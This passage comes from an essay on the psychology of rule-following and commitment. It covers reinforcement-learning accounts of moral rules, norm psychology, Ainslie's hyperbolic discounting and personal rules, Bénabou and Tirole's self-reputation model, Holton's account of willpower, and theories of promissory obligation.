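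Cushman thinks that people can learn to value mental acts, such as calling a rule to mind and applying it, as well as movements. If applying the rule "keep your promises" has usually led to good results, a person may be drawn to apply it much as the rat is drawn to the lever. Cushman offers this as one possible explanation of rules that people state, teach and apply deliberately, which otherwise do not fit easily with the idea that people value actions through habit and outcomes through deliberation.

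### Dislike and disapproval

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people dislike many things without thinking them wrong. In one example, Sam goes to his favorite café every morning until a robber bursts in and threatens to shoot the customers. According to the formula, the value Sam places on going to cafés should fall sharply, and he may never go to one again. But he is unlikely to think it wrong for other people to go, or to feel guilty if he goes back. Ayars concludes that moral judgment needs more than aversion, probably the recognition that an act breaks a rule, though a learned aversion may give that recognition some of its force.

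This is a stronger objection to a theory of moral judgment than to a theory of motives, because Sam's aversion does keep him out of cafés. A man could keep his promises because of a similar aversion and have no opinion about whether he ought to. But most people who keep promises do have an opinion, and they blame people who break promises, whereas Sam doesn't blame people for drinking coffee.

Ayars also finds few signs that people with different histories judge differently. In a study of 8,778 people that Ayars cites, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person in cases like the push, even though boys use physical force more than girls do and watch more violence, and so might be expected to have learned a stronger aversion to pushing. Children as young as three condemn the push. Cushman could reply that the aversion takes very little experience to learn and that nearly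 every child gets that experience. Ayars accepts that this is possible but wants to see evidence for it.

*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) provides more direct evidence that experience matters. In four experiments, 2,328 participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and weighing costs and benefits favored the other. Participants saw the results of each decision before making the next. Over 13 choices, they shifted toward whichever approach had been producing better results, and the shift carried over to later decisions about donations.

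That answers part of Ayars's challenge, since different histories led to different decisions. But many participants seemed to learn about the two strategies in general rather than about particular acts. Someone who has learned that following rules works well may keep following them because he expects good results, which would make him more like a planner than like the sated rat.

Another experiment favors planning. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* reports that participants learned to choose between options that affected how much money they received and what shocks another person suffered. Their choices fitted a model in which they tracked the expected money and the expected shocks separately and valued them afresh each time. A model that stored a single combined value from past results fitted less well. People who choose this way should choose differently as soon as one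 of the outcomes stops mattering to them. However, the task was new to the participants, and people have a lifetime to form a habit of keeping promises.

### Is authority disguised reward?

Someone might conclude from these findings that commitments have no authority of their own. The argument would be that an agent does what it values most, and reward and punishment shaped its values, so when it keeps a rule, it does so for the sake of reward. George Ainslie's theory of willpower, which treats a resolution as a bargain over future rewards, is a related but more elaborate view.

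The first premise is true by definition if "values most" just means "chooses." Suppose the man would rather plant the garden than give to the clinic, and would rather give to the clinic than keep the money. We can assign the options 2, 1 and 0 and say that he picks the one with the highest number. Economists call such an assignment a utility function, and they can construct one for any consistent set of choices among a list of options. A man who plants the garden out of loyalty gets the same numbers as one who plants it out of dread, so we can't tell from the numbers why either of them does it.

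If "values most" means something that could explain a choice, the premise is sometimes false. A smoker may sincerely judge that his health matters more than a cigarette and light the cigarette anyway. We could say that he desired the cigarette more strongly, but unless we can measure the strength of that desire independently, we are again inferring it from what he did. Philosophers also dispute whether a belief about what one ought to do can motivate a person without a separate desire.

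The second premise is too broad. Cushman himself thinks that aversion to incest depends at least partly on an evolved mechanism for detecting kin, which responds to having grown up in the same household. Reward also can't account for every value, because an agent that found nothing rewarding to begin with could never learn from reward. Still, nobody is born with views about promises, and praise and blame plausibly do much to make people care about keeping them.

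So the argument depends on using a motive's origin to infer what it is now a motive for. A woman whose father paid her to learn French verbs may read French novels forty years later, long after his death. The payments help explain why she reads French, but she doesn't read it to get paid.

The sated rat is an even clearer case. Pressing the lever acquired its value through food, but the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants food. Experimenters fed it until it was full to test whether it was pressing to get more. As Cushman puts it, past outcomes established the value, but the value does not refer to any outcome. The more completely reward has turned rule-keeping into a habit, the less accurate it is to say that the agent keeps rules to get rewards.

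Someone who believes in disguised reward could answer that the reward is now internal, and that the man plants the garden for the satisfaction of having kept his word. The bishop Joseph Butler answered a similar claim in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) by arguing that we get pleasure from obtaining something because we already wanted the thing itself, as a hungry person wants food. If the man didn't care about keeping his word, keeping it would give him no satisfaction.

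Butler's reply doesn't quite settle the matter. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out that the desire for the thing could serve a desire for pleasure. People take up hobbies hoping to come to care about them and enjoy the results, and someone might cultivate a concern for his promises for the same reason. To find out what the man ultimately wants, we would need a case in which he could either keep the promise or feel better about it, but not both.

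### A pill for guilt

Suppose someone offers the man with the garden a pill that erases all guilt about breaking his promise, including guilt about taking the pill, and has no other effects. He thinks the clinic would do more good with the money. If only fear of guilt holds him to his promise, he should take the pill and give the money to the clinic. For example, if giving to the clinic has a value of 5 to him and the guilt has a value of −8, he keeps his promise without the pill and should be willing to pay up to 5 for it.

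Sam would probably welcome a similar pill for his fear of cafés, since he sees nothing wrong with buying coffee there. Many people would hesitate over the guilt pill because they would feel that it removed the wrong thing. The man would still have let his friend down, but he would no longer mind.

Refusing the pill doesn't prove that the promise itself moves him. He might doubt that the pill's effect stops at one breach and worry about what he would do next. The pill also removes only the guilt he would feel later, not the discomfort he feels now at the thought of breaking the promise. That discomfort may well extend to taking a pill in order to break his word. The agent in the table would have no use for the pill either. It keeps the rule because V is −5.90, without considering how it would feel afterwards.

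A second pill could also remove the learned discomfort. If he took both and still planted the borders because he had promised, neither expected guilt nor learned aversion would explain why. But he has to decide about the second pill while he still has the discomfort, so we could infer little from a refusal. Most parents would refuse a pill that stopped them from loving their children, but that wouldn't show that they love them to avoid feeling bad.

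### Where the motive comes from

The disguised-reward argument assumes that reward made people care about rules, but some researchers think evolution is largely responsible. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that humans inherit two mechanisms for handling norms, the rules about what members of a group must, may or must not do. One mechanism picks up the norms of the surrounding group. The other stores them and motivates people to comply and to punish violators. Sripada and Stich held that people comply with norms as ultimate ends. An example is leaving a tip in a restaurant one will never visit again. The philosopher Daniel Kelly has since argued that this motivation is psychologically primitive, meaning that it is not made up of emotions or ordinary desires.

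Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts that people can follow norms for their own sake, but thinks general learning can produce the motive. Her example is a Victorian child who learns to stand up whenever an adult enters the room, because adults reward her with smiles and attention. With repetition, standing may become a reflex. Or the feeling of standing up, which has so often come with smiles, may become rewarding in itself. The child then enjoys standing up when an adult comes in, and no longer does it to get attention.

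Heyes also finds the evidence for an inherited mechanism weak. Every society may have norms only because societies with similar problems found roughly similar solutions. Reading is important in many societies, but it is too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it. People also tend to confuse what is common with what is right. After hearing that members of a group usually listen to one kind of music, children disapprove of a member who listens to another, and some explain that it isn't allowed. This confusion would be surprising if an inherited mechanism dealt specifically with requirements.

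Heyes argues that general learning produces a young child's first compliance. On her account, explicit thinking about what is required or forbidden develops later, largely through talking with other people. She calls this thinking a "cognitive gadget," a mental skill that each generation builds in the next through social contact.

Heyes (2022) discusses several objections in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, a response to commentators that she drafted before the article was published. Birch and Theriault thought she had said far too little about what obligation feels like. She agrees, but isn't convinced that it has a distinctive feeling. She thinks that in cases like Birch's example she would feel only a general sense of conflict, as she does when she can't decide whether to switch queues in a supermarket.

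Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews asked what people could be complying with if not a rule. Heyes answers that compliant behavior is whatever behavior other people's reactions maintain. The garden is a problem for this answer because nobody reacts to what the man does with it. Heyes could reply that people's reactions maintain promise-keeping in general, and that planting the garden is an instance of it. But somebody has to classify it as an instance, and when the man does so himself, he seems to be consulting a rule.

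Some researchers want to widen the dispute. In *Neither Human Normativity nor Human Groupness Are in Humanity's Genes*, Kish Bar-On and Lamm (2023) point out how readily social groups form hierarchies, and Heyes accepts that findings from simple, stable groups may not apply to hierarchical ones. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews note that existing theories rely on mechanisms as different as reinforcement learning and inherited adaptations, and they propose a "normative pluralism."

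An inherited motive would have a history of consequences too, since natural selection would have favored it because it helped our ancestors. But it doesn't follow that a man who keeps a promise is trying to leave more descendants. So even if one side clearly won the debate, we would learn how people come to care about norms, but not what they care about when they follow one.

The usual word for the result, "internalization," obscures this question. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* adopts a broad definition for regulators' purposes, under which people have internalized a law if they comply when nobody is monitoring them. By a similar standard, the agent with a V of −5.90 has internalized its rule, and so have the child who enjoys standing up and Hart's man who bares his head in church because he accepts that he should. It is easy to see why Heyes finds the concept too vague to be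 helpful.

The man who hates gardening doesn't fit the first two descriptions very well. He doesn't enjoy planting the borders, and he has never done such a thing for a dead friend before, so the act itself has no history of reward. Its link to his past is that he recognizes it as keeping a promise. Perhaps that recognition is enough to get him to the garden center. Or perhaps it gets him there only because, after a childhood of scoldings, thinking "but I promised" makes him uncomfortable.

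## Personal rules and resolutions

Being scolded in childhood may make people uncomfortable about breaking promises, but few parents scold a child for breaking a rule that only the child knows about. Suppose a nurse who works every third day has made it a rule not to drink on the evening before a shift. She can repeal the rule, and on the evenings when she most wants to, nobody else is there to object. It is unclear how such a rule could bind her.

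Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that a person who breaks a personal rule, even without a witness, risks losing confidence that she will keep it next time. This still explains her commitment by anticipated consequences, but the consequence that matters is her own later conduct.

### Why she changes her mind

The nurse needs a rule because her preference changes as the evening approaches. If she always valued drinking more than a good day at work, she would drink and have no use for a rule.

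The calculation about trust and reputation assumed that people discount the future by the same fraction δ in every period. Someone who discounts in this way and prefers the good day at work a week ahead will still prefer it on the evening itself, because her valuations of the two rewards grow in the same proportion as they get closer. Ainslie thinks that people discount hyperbolically instead:

V = A/(1 + kD)

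Here A is what a reward would be worth if it came at once, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Value falls steeply at first, then much more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose drinking is worth 6 to the nurse on the evening itself, feeling well at work is worth 10 and comes a day later, and k is 1 per day.

| Time until the evening | Value of drinking | Value of a good day at work |
|---|---|---|
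| 3 days | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 day | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Half a day | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| None | 6.00 | 5.00 |

Until half a day beforehand, she would rather stay sober, but after that she would rather drink. A colleague who halved the value of a reward for each day of delay would prefer drinking both on the evening itself (6 to 5) and three days earlier (0.75 to 0.625), so he would drink before every shift and never wish he were someone who didn't.

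Ainslie reports that people and pigeons both switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as the smaller one gets close. Some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to keep the tempting option from appearing. People switch even when the smaller reward is not immediate. Those who preferred $50 in a year to $100 in three years often preferred the $100 when both payments were three years further off. This counts against the rival view that people give in only when something arouses an appetite, since $50 a year away does not arouse one.

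However, some adults discount money at a nearly constant rate. Ainslie thinks they have learned self-control techniques that compensate for a steeper underlying discount curve. He may be right, but if his theory is also compatible with a constant rate, adults' choices about money can't easily refute it.

### Four evenings at once

So far the nurse has considered only one evening. Suppose she adds up the values of the next four.

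| Evening | Drinking | Staying sober |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| In 3 days | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| In 6 days | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| In 9 days | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Total | 8.96 | 9.16 |

If she had to decide now for all four evenings together, she would choose to stay sober, even though the first is tonight. The margin is small, and with only three evenings she would choose to drink, by 8.36 to 8.25. Adding up the evenings doesn't change her colleague's choice. He values drinking and sobriety in the ratio of 6 to 5 on every evening, so the totals have the same ratio however many evenings he includes.

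In 2001, the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people choose more patiently when one choice settles a whole series. For each student, they looked for a pair of payments where he would take the smaller one today, but the larger, later one if both were delayed by ten more days. They then told students that the same choice would come up five times. Bénabou and Tirole report in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) that 84% of those who had to choose once for the whole series took the larger, later payments. Ainslie and a colleague found that rats choosing between amounts of sugar water also became more patient when one choice settled the next three trials, so the effect doesn't seem to require a culture that praises self-restraint.

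But the nurse doesn't have to decide about all four evenings at once. Judged from tonight, her best plan is to drink now and stay sober on the other three evenings, which is worth 10.16. In three days she can make the same plan again, so she could drink before every shift while always sincerely intending to stop.

### What tonight predicts

Ainslie's solution depends on self-prediction, which means using a forecast of one's own future choices to make the present one. The nurse doesn't know whether she will keep her rule next week, and her best evidence is what she does tonight. She then treats tonight as a test case for the series, because if she drinks she will expect to drink next time too, and she can expect to stay sober only if she does so now.

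Drinking tonight is worth 6 to her and staying sober 5, so she loses 1 by staying sober. For simplicity, suppose she will either keep the rule on all three later evenings or break it on all three. Keeping it is worth a total of 4.16 to her now and breaking it 2.96, a difference of 1.20. Staying sober tonight is therefore better for her only if a lapse would lower her chance of keeping the rule later by more than 1/1.20, or about 0.83.

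That condition is demanding. If she thinks she would keep the rule with a probability of 0.95 after staying sober tonight and 0.05 after drinking, staying sober protects 0.90 × 1.20, or 1.08, and she should stay sober. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, it protects only 0.72, and she should drink. Over ten evenings the later stake rises to 2.29, so a fall of 0.44 in the probability is enough, but she then has to believe that tonight's choice will affect what she does almost a month from now.

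Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, stresses that predicting our own choice affects that choice. If a dieter looks at a tempting dish and guesses that she will resist it, her diet seems likelier to succeed, so she has more to lose by eating. Then she thinks of a plausible excuse and suspects that she will use it and later decide that it was a lapse. The diet now looks less promising, so she has less to protect. Her incentives may have hardly changed, yet her decision can go either way. Ainslie thinks this is why we can't predict such choices from people's incentives alone, and why the choices feel free.

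Ainslie compares a person's successive states of motivation to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does worse if all of them cheat. Countries with nuclear weapons face a similar problem, since any of them might gain from using one once, but a single use would make others more likely. The comparison isn't exact, because a country can retaliate, while the nurse next week can't punish the nurse who drank tonight. She can only conclude that the rule has failed and that there is no point in keeping it.

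People seldom describe their self-control in these terms, and experiments offer only modest support. Kirby and Guastello let some of their students choose afresh each time. Bénabou and Tirole report that 33% of these students switched to the larger payment merely because they knew the choice would recur. When students were also told that their current choice was the best indication of their later ones, the figure was 46%, but with so few students the difference could have been due to chance. So the evidence that people are more patient when they choose for a whole series is stronger than the evidence that they treat a single choice as a precedent.

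Ainslie relies partly on a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso. A smoker trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Refusing seems worthwhile only if her future smoking is in doubt, although one cigarette does the same small harm in every case. Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent.

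The example is persuasive about smoking but less so about promises. Suppose the angel tells the man with the garden that he will keep all his other promises whatever he does about this one. He then has no habit to protect. Many people would still say he owes his friend the garden, and he might plant it for that reason. The smoker made her resolution to become a non-smoker, so she loses interest in it when the angel settles that question, but the man didn't make his promise in order to become reliable.

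### Why a single lapse should matter

The nurse's calculation works only if a lapse tonight would greatly change her expectations. If she already knew exactly how strong her will was, she would learn very little from one more evening. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, economists who build on Ainslie's work, complain that he is "elusive" about why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely. They answer that people remember their motives imperfectly.

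Someone who gave in to a craving last month can usually remember giving in, but she can't recall how strong the craving felt. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people remember hunger, pain and craving poorly once they are calm. People also have an incentive to remember themselves as strong. Actions are harder to misremember than feelings, especially if they left a trace such as an empty bottle, so people judge their willpower by what they did, much as a stranger would. Bénabou and Tirole call the result a reputation with oneself.

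A simplified version of their model shows how this reputation could restrain someone. On each of two evenings, a student can relax, which is worth 2, or start work. If she finishes, she gains 10 but loses 4 to effort. If she starts and gives up, she gains 4. She doesn't know whether she is strong-willed or weak-willed. Halfway through the evening, the remaining effort feels like 5 to a strong-willed student and like 7 to a weak-willed one. Finishing brings 6 more than giving up, so on a single evening the strong-willed student finishes and the weak-willed one stops.

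Relaxing also tempts her before she starts, when it feels worth 5. Work will bring her a net 6 if she is strong-willed and 4 if she isn't, so she starts only if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to be strong-willed. Suppose she starts work on the first evening with that much confidence, turns out to be weak-willed, and considers stopping. If she stops and remembers it on the second evening, she will know she is weak-willed and won't start, so she will get 2 instead of the 4 she could have had from a half-finished evening.

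Stopping on the first evening therefore puts 2 at risk. The weak-willed student needs only 1 more to make finishing worthwhile, so she finishes if she is more than 50% likely to remember a lapse. Finishing keeps her from getting proof that she is weak-willed, but it doesn't prove that she is strong-willed, because on these numbers weak-willed students finish too.

This would explain why it helps people to write down what they eat or spend. A record makes a lapse harder to forget, even though it doesn't prevent one. Bénabou and Tirole also argue that a child whose strict parents make her finish her homework learns nothing about her own will, because the pressure would have made her finish it whether her will was strong or weak. If she starts out doubting herself, she may reach adulthood without the confidence to try controlling herself, and look for someone else to do it.

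Ainslie uses a hyperbolic discount curve, whereas in Bénabou and Tirole's model people overweight whatever is immediate but discount everything later at a constant rate. Ainslie objects that people who discounted this way would have little reason to bundle their choices unless they already valued the distant future highly. But in both theories, people keep their rules because they fear what a lapse would reveal about them and lead them to do.

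### Loopholes and compulsions

If a lapse matters because it is evidence about later choices, a lapse that is no evidence about them is harmless. The nurse may tell herself that drinking tonight doesn't count because it is a friend's birthday. Sometimes this is reasonable, since the friend has only one birthday a year, but she could make the same excuse on other friends' birthdays and on New Year's Eve. Ainslie thinks temptation often depends less on how close a reward is than on whether the person can find a way to treat the present case as an exception.

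Ainslie therefore expects people to do best with bright lines, which are boundaries they can't shift a little without inviting further shifts. A recovering alcoholic can draw one between some drinking and none. A dieter has no such obvious line, because she has to eat something and can switch to a more lenient published diet when hers is inconvenient. Ainslie cites figures suggesting that about half of alcoholics eventually quit, whereas only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight for good. The contrast fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because bodies resist weight loss for reasons unrelated to the clarity of rules.

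A person can also make exceptions harder by ceasing to see the rule as a rule. Ainslie contrasts someone who gives up meat to conserve the earth's resources with someone who believes that eating animals is murder. The first can eat a sausage at a wedding and do almost no damage to the planet. For the second, one sausage would raise doubts about her whole character. Because she has more to lose from a lapse, she finds it easier to abstain, and she may come to find meat disgusting. She would probably then say that she is following her beliefs and doesn't need willpower.

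A person with that much at stake loses a lot by lapsing. After breaking such a rule, she can either give up her view of herself or deny that she lapsed. Ainslie thinks she usually loses less by denying it, and that such denial is a major source of hypocrisy even when there is nobody else to deceive. If she admits the lapse, she may stop trying altogether. Clinicians have described recovering alcoholics and dieters who, after a single slip, suddenly lose faith in their ability to resist and then binge. In one experiment that Ainslie cites, alcoholics' craving followed from believing they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had.

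Bénabou and Tirole explain excessive rigidity by adding excuses to their model. On some evenings work really is harder, perhaps because the student is ill, and even a strong-willed student should stop. The ideal rule would let her stop only on those evenings. She can keep such a rule if she can later tell whether she was ill. If she could have invented the illness, she will later find stopping suspicious whatever the reason, and the flexible rule can break down. She may then give in on ordinary evenings too, or insist on working when she is ill.

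In the worst case, a strong-willed person acts in ways that do her more harm than good, just to avoid looking weak to herself. Bénabou and Tirole give the examples of the miser, the workaholic and the anorexic. According to their model, such people are afraid that they care too little about the future, though to an observer they seem to care too much. The model also implies that they are more likely to behave like this when they have little confidence in themselves and when excuses are hard to check.

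Some people seem to know that their own rules are too strict. In experiments by Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson that Bénabou and Tirole describe, about a quarter of participants chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value. They explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible, such as the rent. They could have bought the prize with the cash, so its only advantage was that it overrode their restraint.

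### Effective and Necessary

The philosopher Richard Holton doubts that expectations of this kind are what usually keep people to their resolutions. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, starts from a smoker who wants to give up soon but would also enjoy the next cigarette. She can apparently have both, by smoking this one and giving up afterwards. Her wish to quit gives her a reason to refuse this cigarette only if she holds two beliefs:

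- **Effective:** if she resists this cigarette, she will give up for good.
- **Necessary:** if she doesn't resist it, she won't give up for good.

A reasonable smoker who knew the facts about quitting would find it hard to believe that one refusal means she will hold out, or that one failure means she can't quit later. The first refusal may be the easiest, and the next few weeks may be harder. Many people give up smoking only after several failed attempts.

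Ainslie's account doesn't require the nurse to be certain. Effective would mean that her chance of keeping the rule after staying sober is 1, and Necessary would mean that her chance after drinking is 0, so the difference would be more than the 0.83 she needs. But Holton's doubts lower the first number and raise the second, and it doesn't take much doubt to bring the difference below 0.83. Suppose she thinks she has a 70% chance of keeping the rule if she stays sober tonight and a 20% chance if she drinks. The difference of 0.5 is still a strong link between tonight and later evenings, but it is far too small over four evenings and would be just enough over ten.

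The nurse could also be wrong about the odds. A person who exaggerates the importance of each lapse will keep her rules better than one who judges it accurately, at least until she lapses. Ainslie's account can allow for this as a theory of what moves people. But the nurse would find it uncomfortable to accept about herself, because once she knew she was exaggerating, she would have less reason to stay sober.

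A strong desire to be resolute might also explain her restraint, since she can't satisfy that desire by drinking tonight and stopping later. Holton suspects that a desire strong enough to explain restraint in every case would be close to a fetish. Most people who want to stop smoking care about their lungs, and only a few care as much about being resolute.

### Whether resisting is a struggle

Holton's main objection is that both explanations get the experience of resisting temptation wrong. Resisting usually feels like hard work, but if a smoker resisted because her desire to quit was stronger than her desire to smoke, it should feel like getting what she most wants. People who suppress their emotions or control their attention also show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure.

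Ainslie can explain some of this. He argues that close choices take more effort than clear ones, and that resisting becomes easy when a person is sure she won't give in. Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath report little difficulty abstaining, even though some smoke on the other six days. By the nurse's figures, staying sober is at best slightly better than drinking, and how much better depends on a forecast that can change from minute to minute. We should therefore expect her to find the evening tiring.

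Holton accepts that hard choices, even choosing from a long and attractive menu, can also feel like a struggle. But he points out that we don't regret the dish we didn't order in the way we regret abandoning a resolution, which can make us ashamed. Ainslie might reply that the shame comes from what we learn about ourselves when we lapse. Introspection may not be able to settle this, and Holton himself says that subjective experience is notoriously misleading.

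Holton refers to a different criticism from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who objects that the idea of bargaining treats an agent as a series of momentary selves, each with its own interests. Bratman thinks of a person as one agent who persists through time and makes plans. An important use of plans, in his view, is to settle questions in advance so that she can coordinate her later actions. The nurse might agree to cover a colleague's early start because she has already decided to be sober tomorrow. If she reopened the negotiation every evening, she couldn't rely on that decision.

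The metaphor is also strained on its own terms. Two farmers can bargain because each has something the other wants, but Thursday's nurse has nothing to offer Monday's nurse, who will no longer exist by Thursday if we take the metaphor literally. If Monday's nurse were a separate person, it would also be odd for her to count Thursday's good day as a benefit to herself, as she does when she adds up the figures in the table.

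Ainslie could drop the idea of separate selves without losing much. The calculation needs only one person whose preferences change and who can foresee the change, and Holton notes that Robert Nozick and Alfred Mele have restated the theory roughly this way. But the restated theory would still leave out what Bratman finds most important. It treats the nurse's earlier decision as evidence about what she will do, whereas she probably thinks she has already decided what to do.

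### Not reopening the question

Holton's alternative treats a resolution as a state of mind distinct from desire. A resolution can move someone directly, without a further desire to be resolute, even after the desire behind it has faded. He thinks people can stick to a resolution even when it isn't stronger than the temptation, because they also have a separate faculty of willpower, which they use mainly to avoid reconsidering what they have resolved.

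For Holton, reconsidering a resolution means suspending it and letting the decision go either way. He compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. Under temptation, a person who reconsiders is likely to change her mind, partly because the temptation distorts her judgment. But she can't just stop thinking about the resolution, because a smoker who isn't thinking about cigarettes may find that she has lit one. She needs to do what Holton calls rehearsal, which is reminding herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without treating the matter as open.

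Holton answers the worry that we can't control our thoughts so precisely by arguing that a chain of thoughts is easier to stop than a single thought. Trying not to think of something usually brings it to mind, so we fail at once if asked not to think of the number two. But most of us could easily comply with a request not to work out a long multiplication. Similarly, the nurse can't help thinking of wine, but she may be able to avoid working through the case for having some.

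Holton finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see the cookies did much worse, even when those cookies were the reward for waiting. The successful ones sang, covered their eyes or played with their feet, and sometimes quietly reminded themselves that they were waiting for two cookies. One took a nap. These results fit the idea that it is safer not to reconsider whether to wait better than the idea that children resist by dwelling on how much they stand to gain. However, four-year-olds may not rely much on personal rules in this situation.

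Expected consequences still matter in this account. A person can have enough willpower to refuse a glass of wine and decide that it isn't worth the effort. Someone who doesn't believe Effective is unlikely to make the effort, and someone who believes Necessary has a strong motive to make it. But Holton thinks a person's desire to hold out need not be stronger than the temptation. If her willpower is strong, even a weak desire to be resolute may be enough. He compares this to running a mile, where the result depends on both how much the runner wants to win and the state of her legs.

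Ainslie replies that people sometimes reconsider and still resist, either by keeping a resolution after thinking it over in front of the temptation or by forming a new one on the spot. He quotes William James's description of a person who holds both options in view and realizes "how much he is making himself lose." If the nurse sits at the bar with a full glass in front of her, honestly considers whether to drink it, and goes home, a refusal to reconsider can't explain why she didn't drink.

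Holton could reply that she was only rehearsing her reasons and that the question was never really open. He admits that there are many states between rehearsal and reconsideration, so he can often give this reply, perhaps too often. If every success counts as rehearsal and every failure as reconsideration, the distinction explains nothing. It would help to have a sign other than the outcome that she had suspended her resolution. One possible sign is that she had stopped relying on it, for instance by telephoning the ward to say that she might not be in.

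The two accounts may describe different parts of the same evening. Ainslie himself accepts that diverting attention works for a while, but he thinks it is too unstable to keep someone sober for a year. The nurse may get through the first hour by talking about something else. In the second hour, when a friend has put the wine list in front of her, she may hold out by thinking about what it would mean to break the rule again.

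### Whether willpower runs out

Holton's evidence that willpower is a separate faculty came from then-recent experiments on ego depletion, the supposed tendency of self-control to weaken with use. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes while chocolates were available gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles. In another, people who had suppressed their feelings during a film couldn't squeeze a handgrip for as long afterward. Holton argued that if only the strength of particular desires and resolutions mattered, refusing chocolate should not affect how long people persist at puzzles. A general capacity that tires like a muscle would explain the effect.

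That evidence now looks much weaker. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported that a standard depletion procedure, run in 23 laboratories, had an average effect close to zero. A later project, which Kathleen Vohs led across 36 laboratories, also found little or no effect. Some researchers still defend ego depletion and argue that the tasks in such studies are too mild to tire anyone. If the effect exists, it is probably small, at least with brief laboratory tasks.

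Even the positive results didn't clearly support the idea that willpower works like a muscle. Ainslie points to a study by Mark Muraven, one of the original researchers, in which people who merely expected a demanding task later showed the same loss of self-control as people who had already done one. A muscle doesn't tire before it is used. Ainslie concludes that what runs low is willingness, because people who have been good, or are about to be, demand less of themselves. He also asks why a general capacity for self-control should work so much better against smoking than against overeating.

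Holton's account could be true even if ego depletion isn't real. He noted at the time that the experiments, even if sound, didn't show that willpower works by blocking reconsideration. The nurse could still keep her rule by refusing to reopen the question, whether or not refusing tires her. But Holton has lost his best evidence that she does so with a distinct faculty, one that can be strong or weak regardless of what she wants and intends.

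### Whether a resolution binds

Whether the nurse ought to keep her rule is a separate question from what gets her to bed sober, and it is a difficult one for anyone who thinks that a resolution has normative force. Holton describes a young smoker who has good reason to quit soon, though it hardly matters whether she quits today or next week. It seems reasonable for her to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, and to smoke it if she has resolved to stop next week, so the resolution appears to make all the difference. But Bratman argues that nobody can create a reason to do something merely by intending to do it, because people could then justify any foolish plan by adopting it.

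On Ainslie's theory, the smoker has an ordinary reason to keep her resolution, because breaking it would damage her confidence in herself. Holton agrees that this is sometimes important but says it may not always outweigh the pleasure of the cigarette. He proposes that a resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider when she is prompted to by the temptation it was meant to defeat. If she does reconsider, it doesn't give her a decisive reason to refuse the cigarette. In this respect, a resolution resembles the reasons that, for Joseph Raz, exclude other reasons from consideration.

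Holton defends the policy of not reopening such questions on the grounds that people who follow it generally do better by their own standards. A resolution therefore belongs in the top-right cell of the table of promises and motives. The benefits of being resolute justify keeping it, but the person who keeps it isn't thinking about those benefits, and might well give in if she started to.

The policy has limits. Someone who has resolved to go two days without water, just to see what it is like, should reconsider when she becomes desperately thirsty, and Holton would call her stubborn if she refused. The policy also does not protect a rule from calm second thoughts. Suppose the nurse reviews her rule on a free afternoon, with no wine in the house, and decides that one glass before a shift does no harm. She may be mistaken, but she has released herself from the rule, and nobody else has standing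 to complain that she broke it.

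## What a promise adds: practice, expectation and the power to bind oneself

Suppose the nurse tells her sister, "I promise not to drink before a shift." If she decides on a free afternoon that one glass would do no harm, she is still bound, because only her sister can release her. If she drinks anyway, her sister can complain. Yet the wine, the work and the nurse's reasons for staying sober are the same as before. The only difference is that she told her sister she wouldn't drink, intending to bind herself by saying so.

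In the *Treatise*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume calls the creation of an obligation by an act of will "one of the most mysterious and incomprehensible operations that can possibly be imagined." He disparagingly compares it to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ.

The motive for keeping promises also puzzled Hume. A father has a natural inclination to care for his children as well as a duty to. But Hume says people would never feel inclined to keep promises if they thought promises had no moral force. A sense of duty can't explain what the duty is, because anyone who has that sense already believes that promises are binding.

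Hume's solution was that people invented promises because they had an interest in being trusted. That interest is not at stake for the man with the garden, so if he has a duty, it needs another explanation. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in the practice of promising, in the promisee's expectations, or in people's power to bind themselves.

### Doing one's part

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treats a promise as a move in a practice, much like a home run in baseball. Nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball, and nobody can promise without a practice whose central rule is that people who say "I promise to do X" are to do X, unless they have an excuse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument has roughly these steps:

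1. The practice of promising is just.
2. Someone who promises voluntarily uses the practice for his own ends.
3. Anyone who voluntarily uses a just practice for his own ends has a duty to do his part under its rules.
4. The promisor's part is to do what he promised.

Breaking a promise is therefore a kind of free-riding, like traveling on a bus without a ticket. A fare dodger takes unfair advantage of the paying passengers even if nobody notices and the bus would have run anyway. Similarly, secretly breaking a promise can be unfair without damaging the practice of promising.

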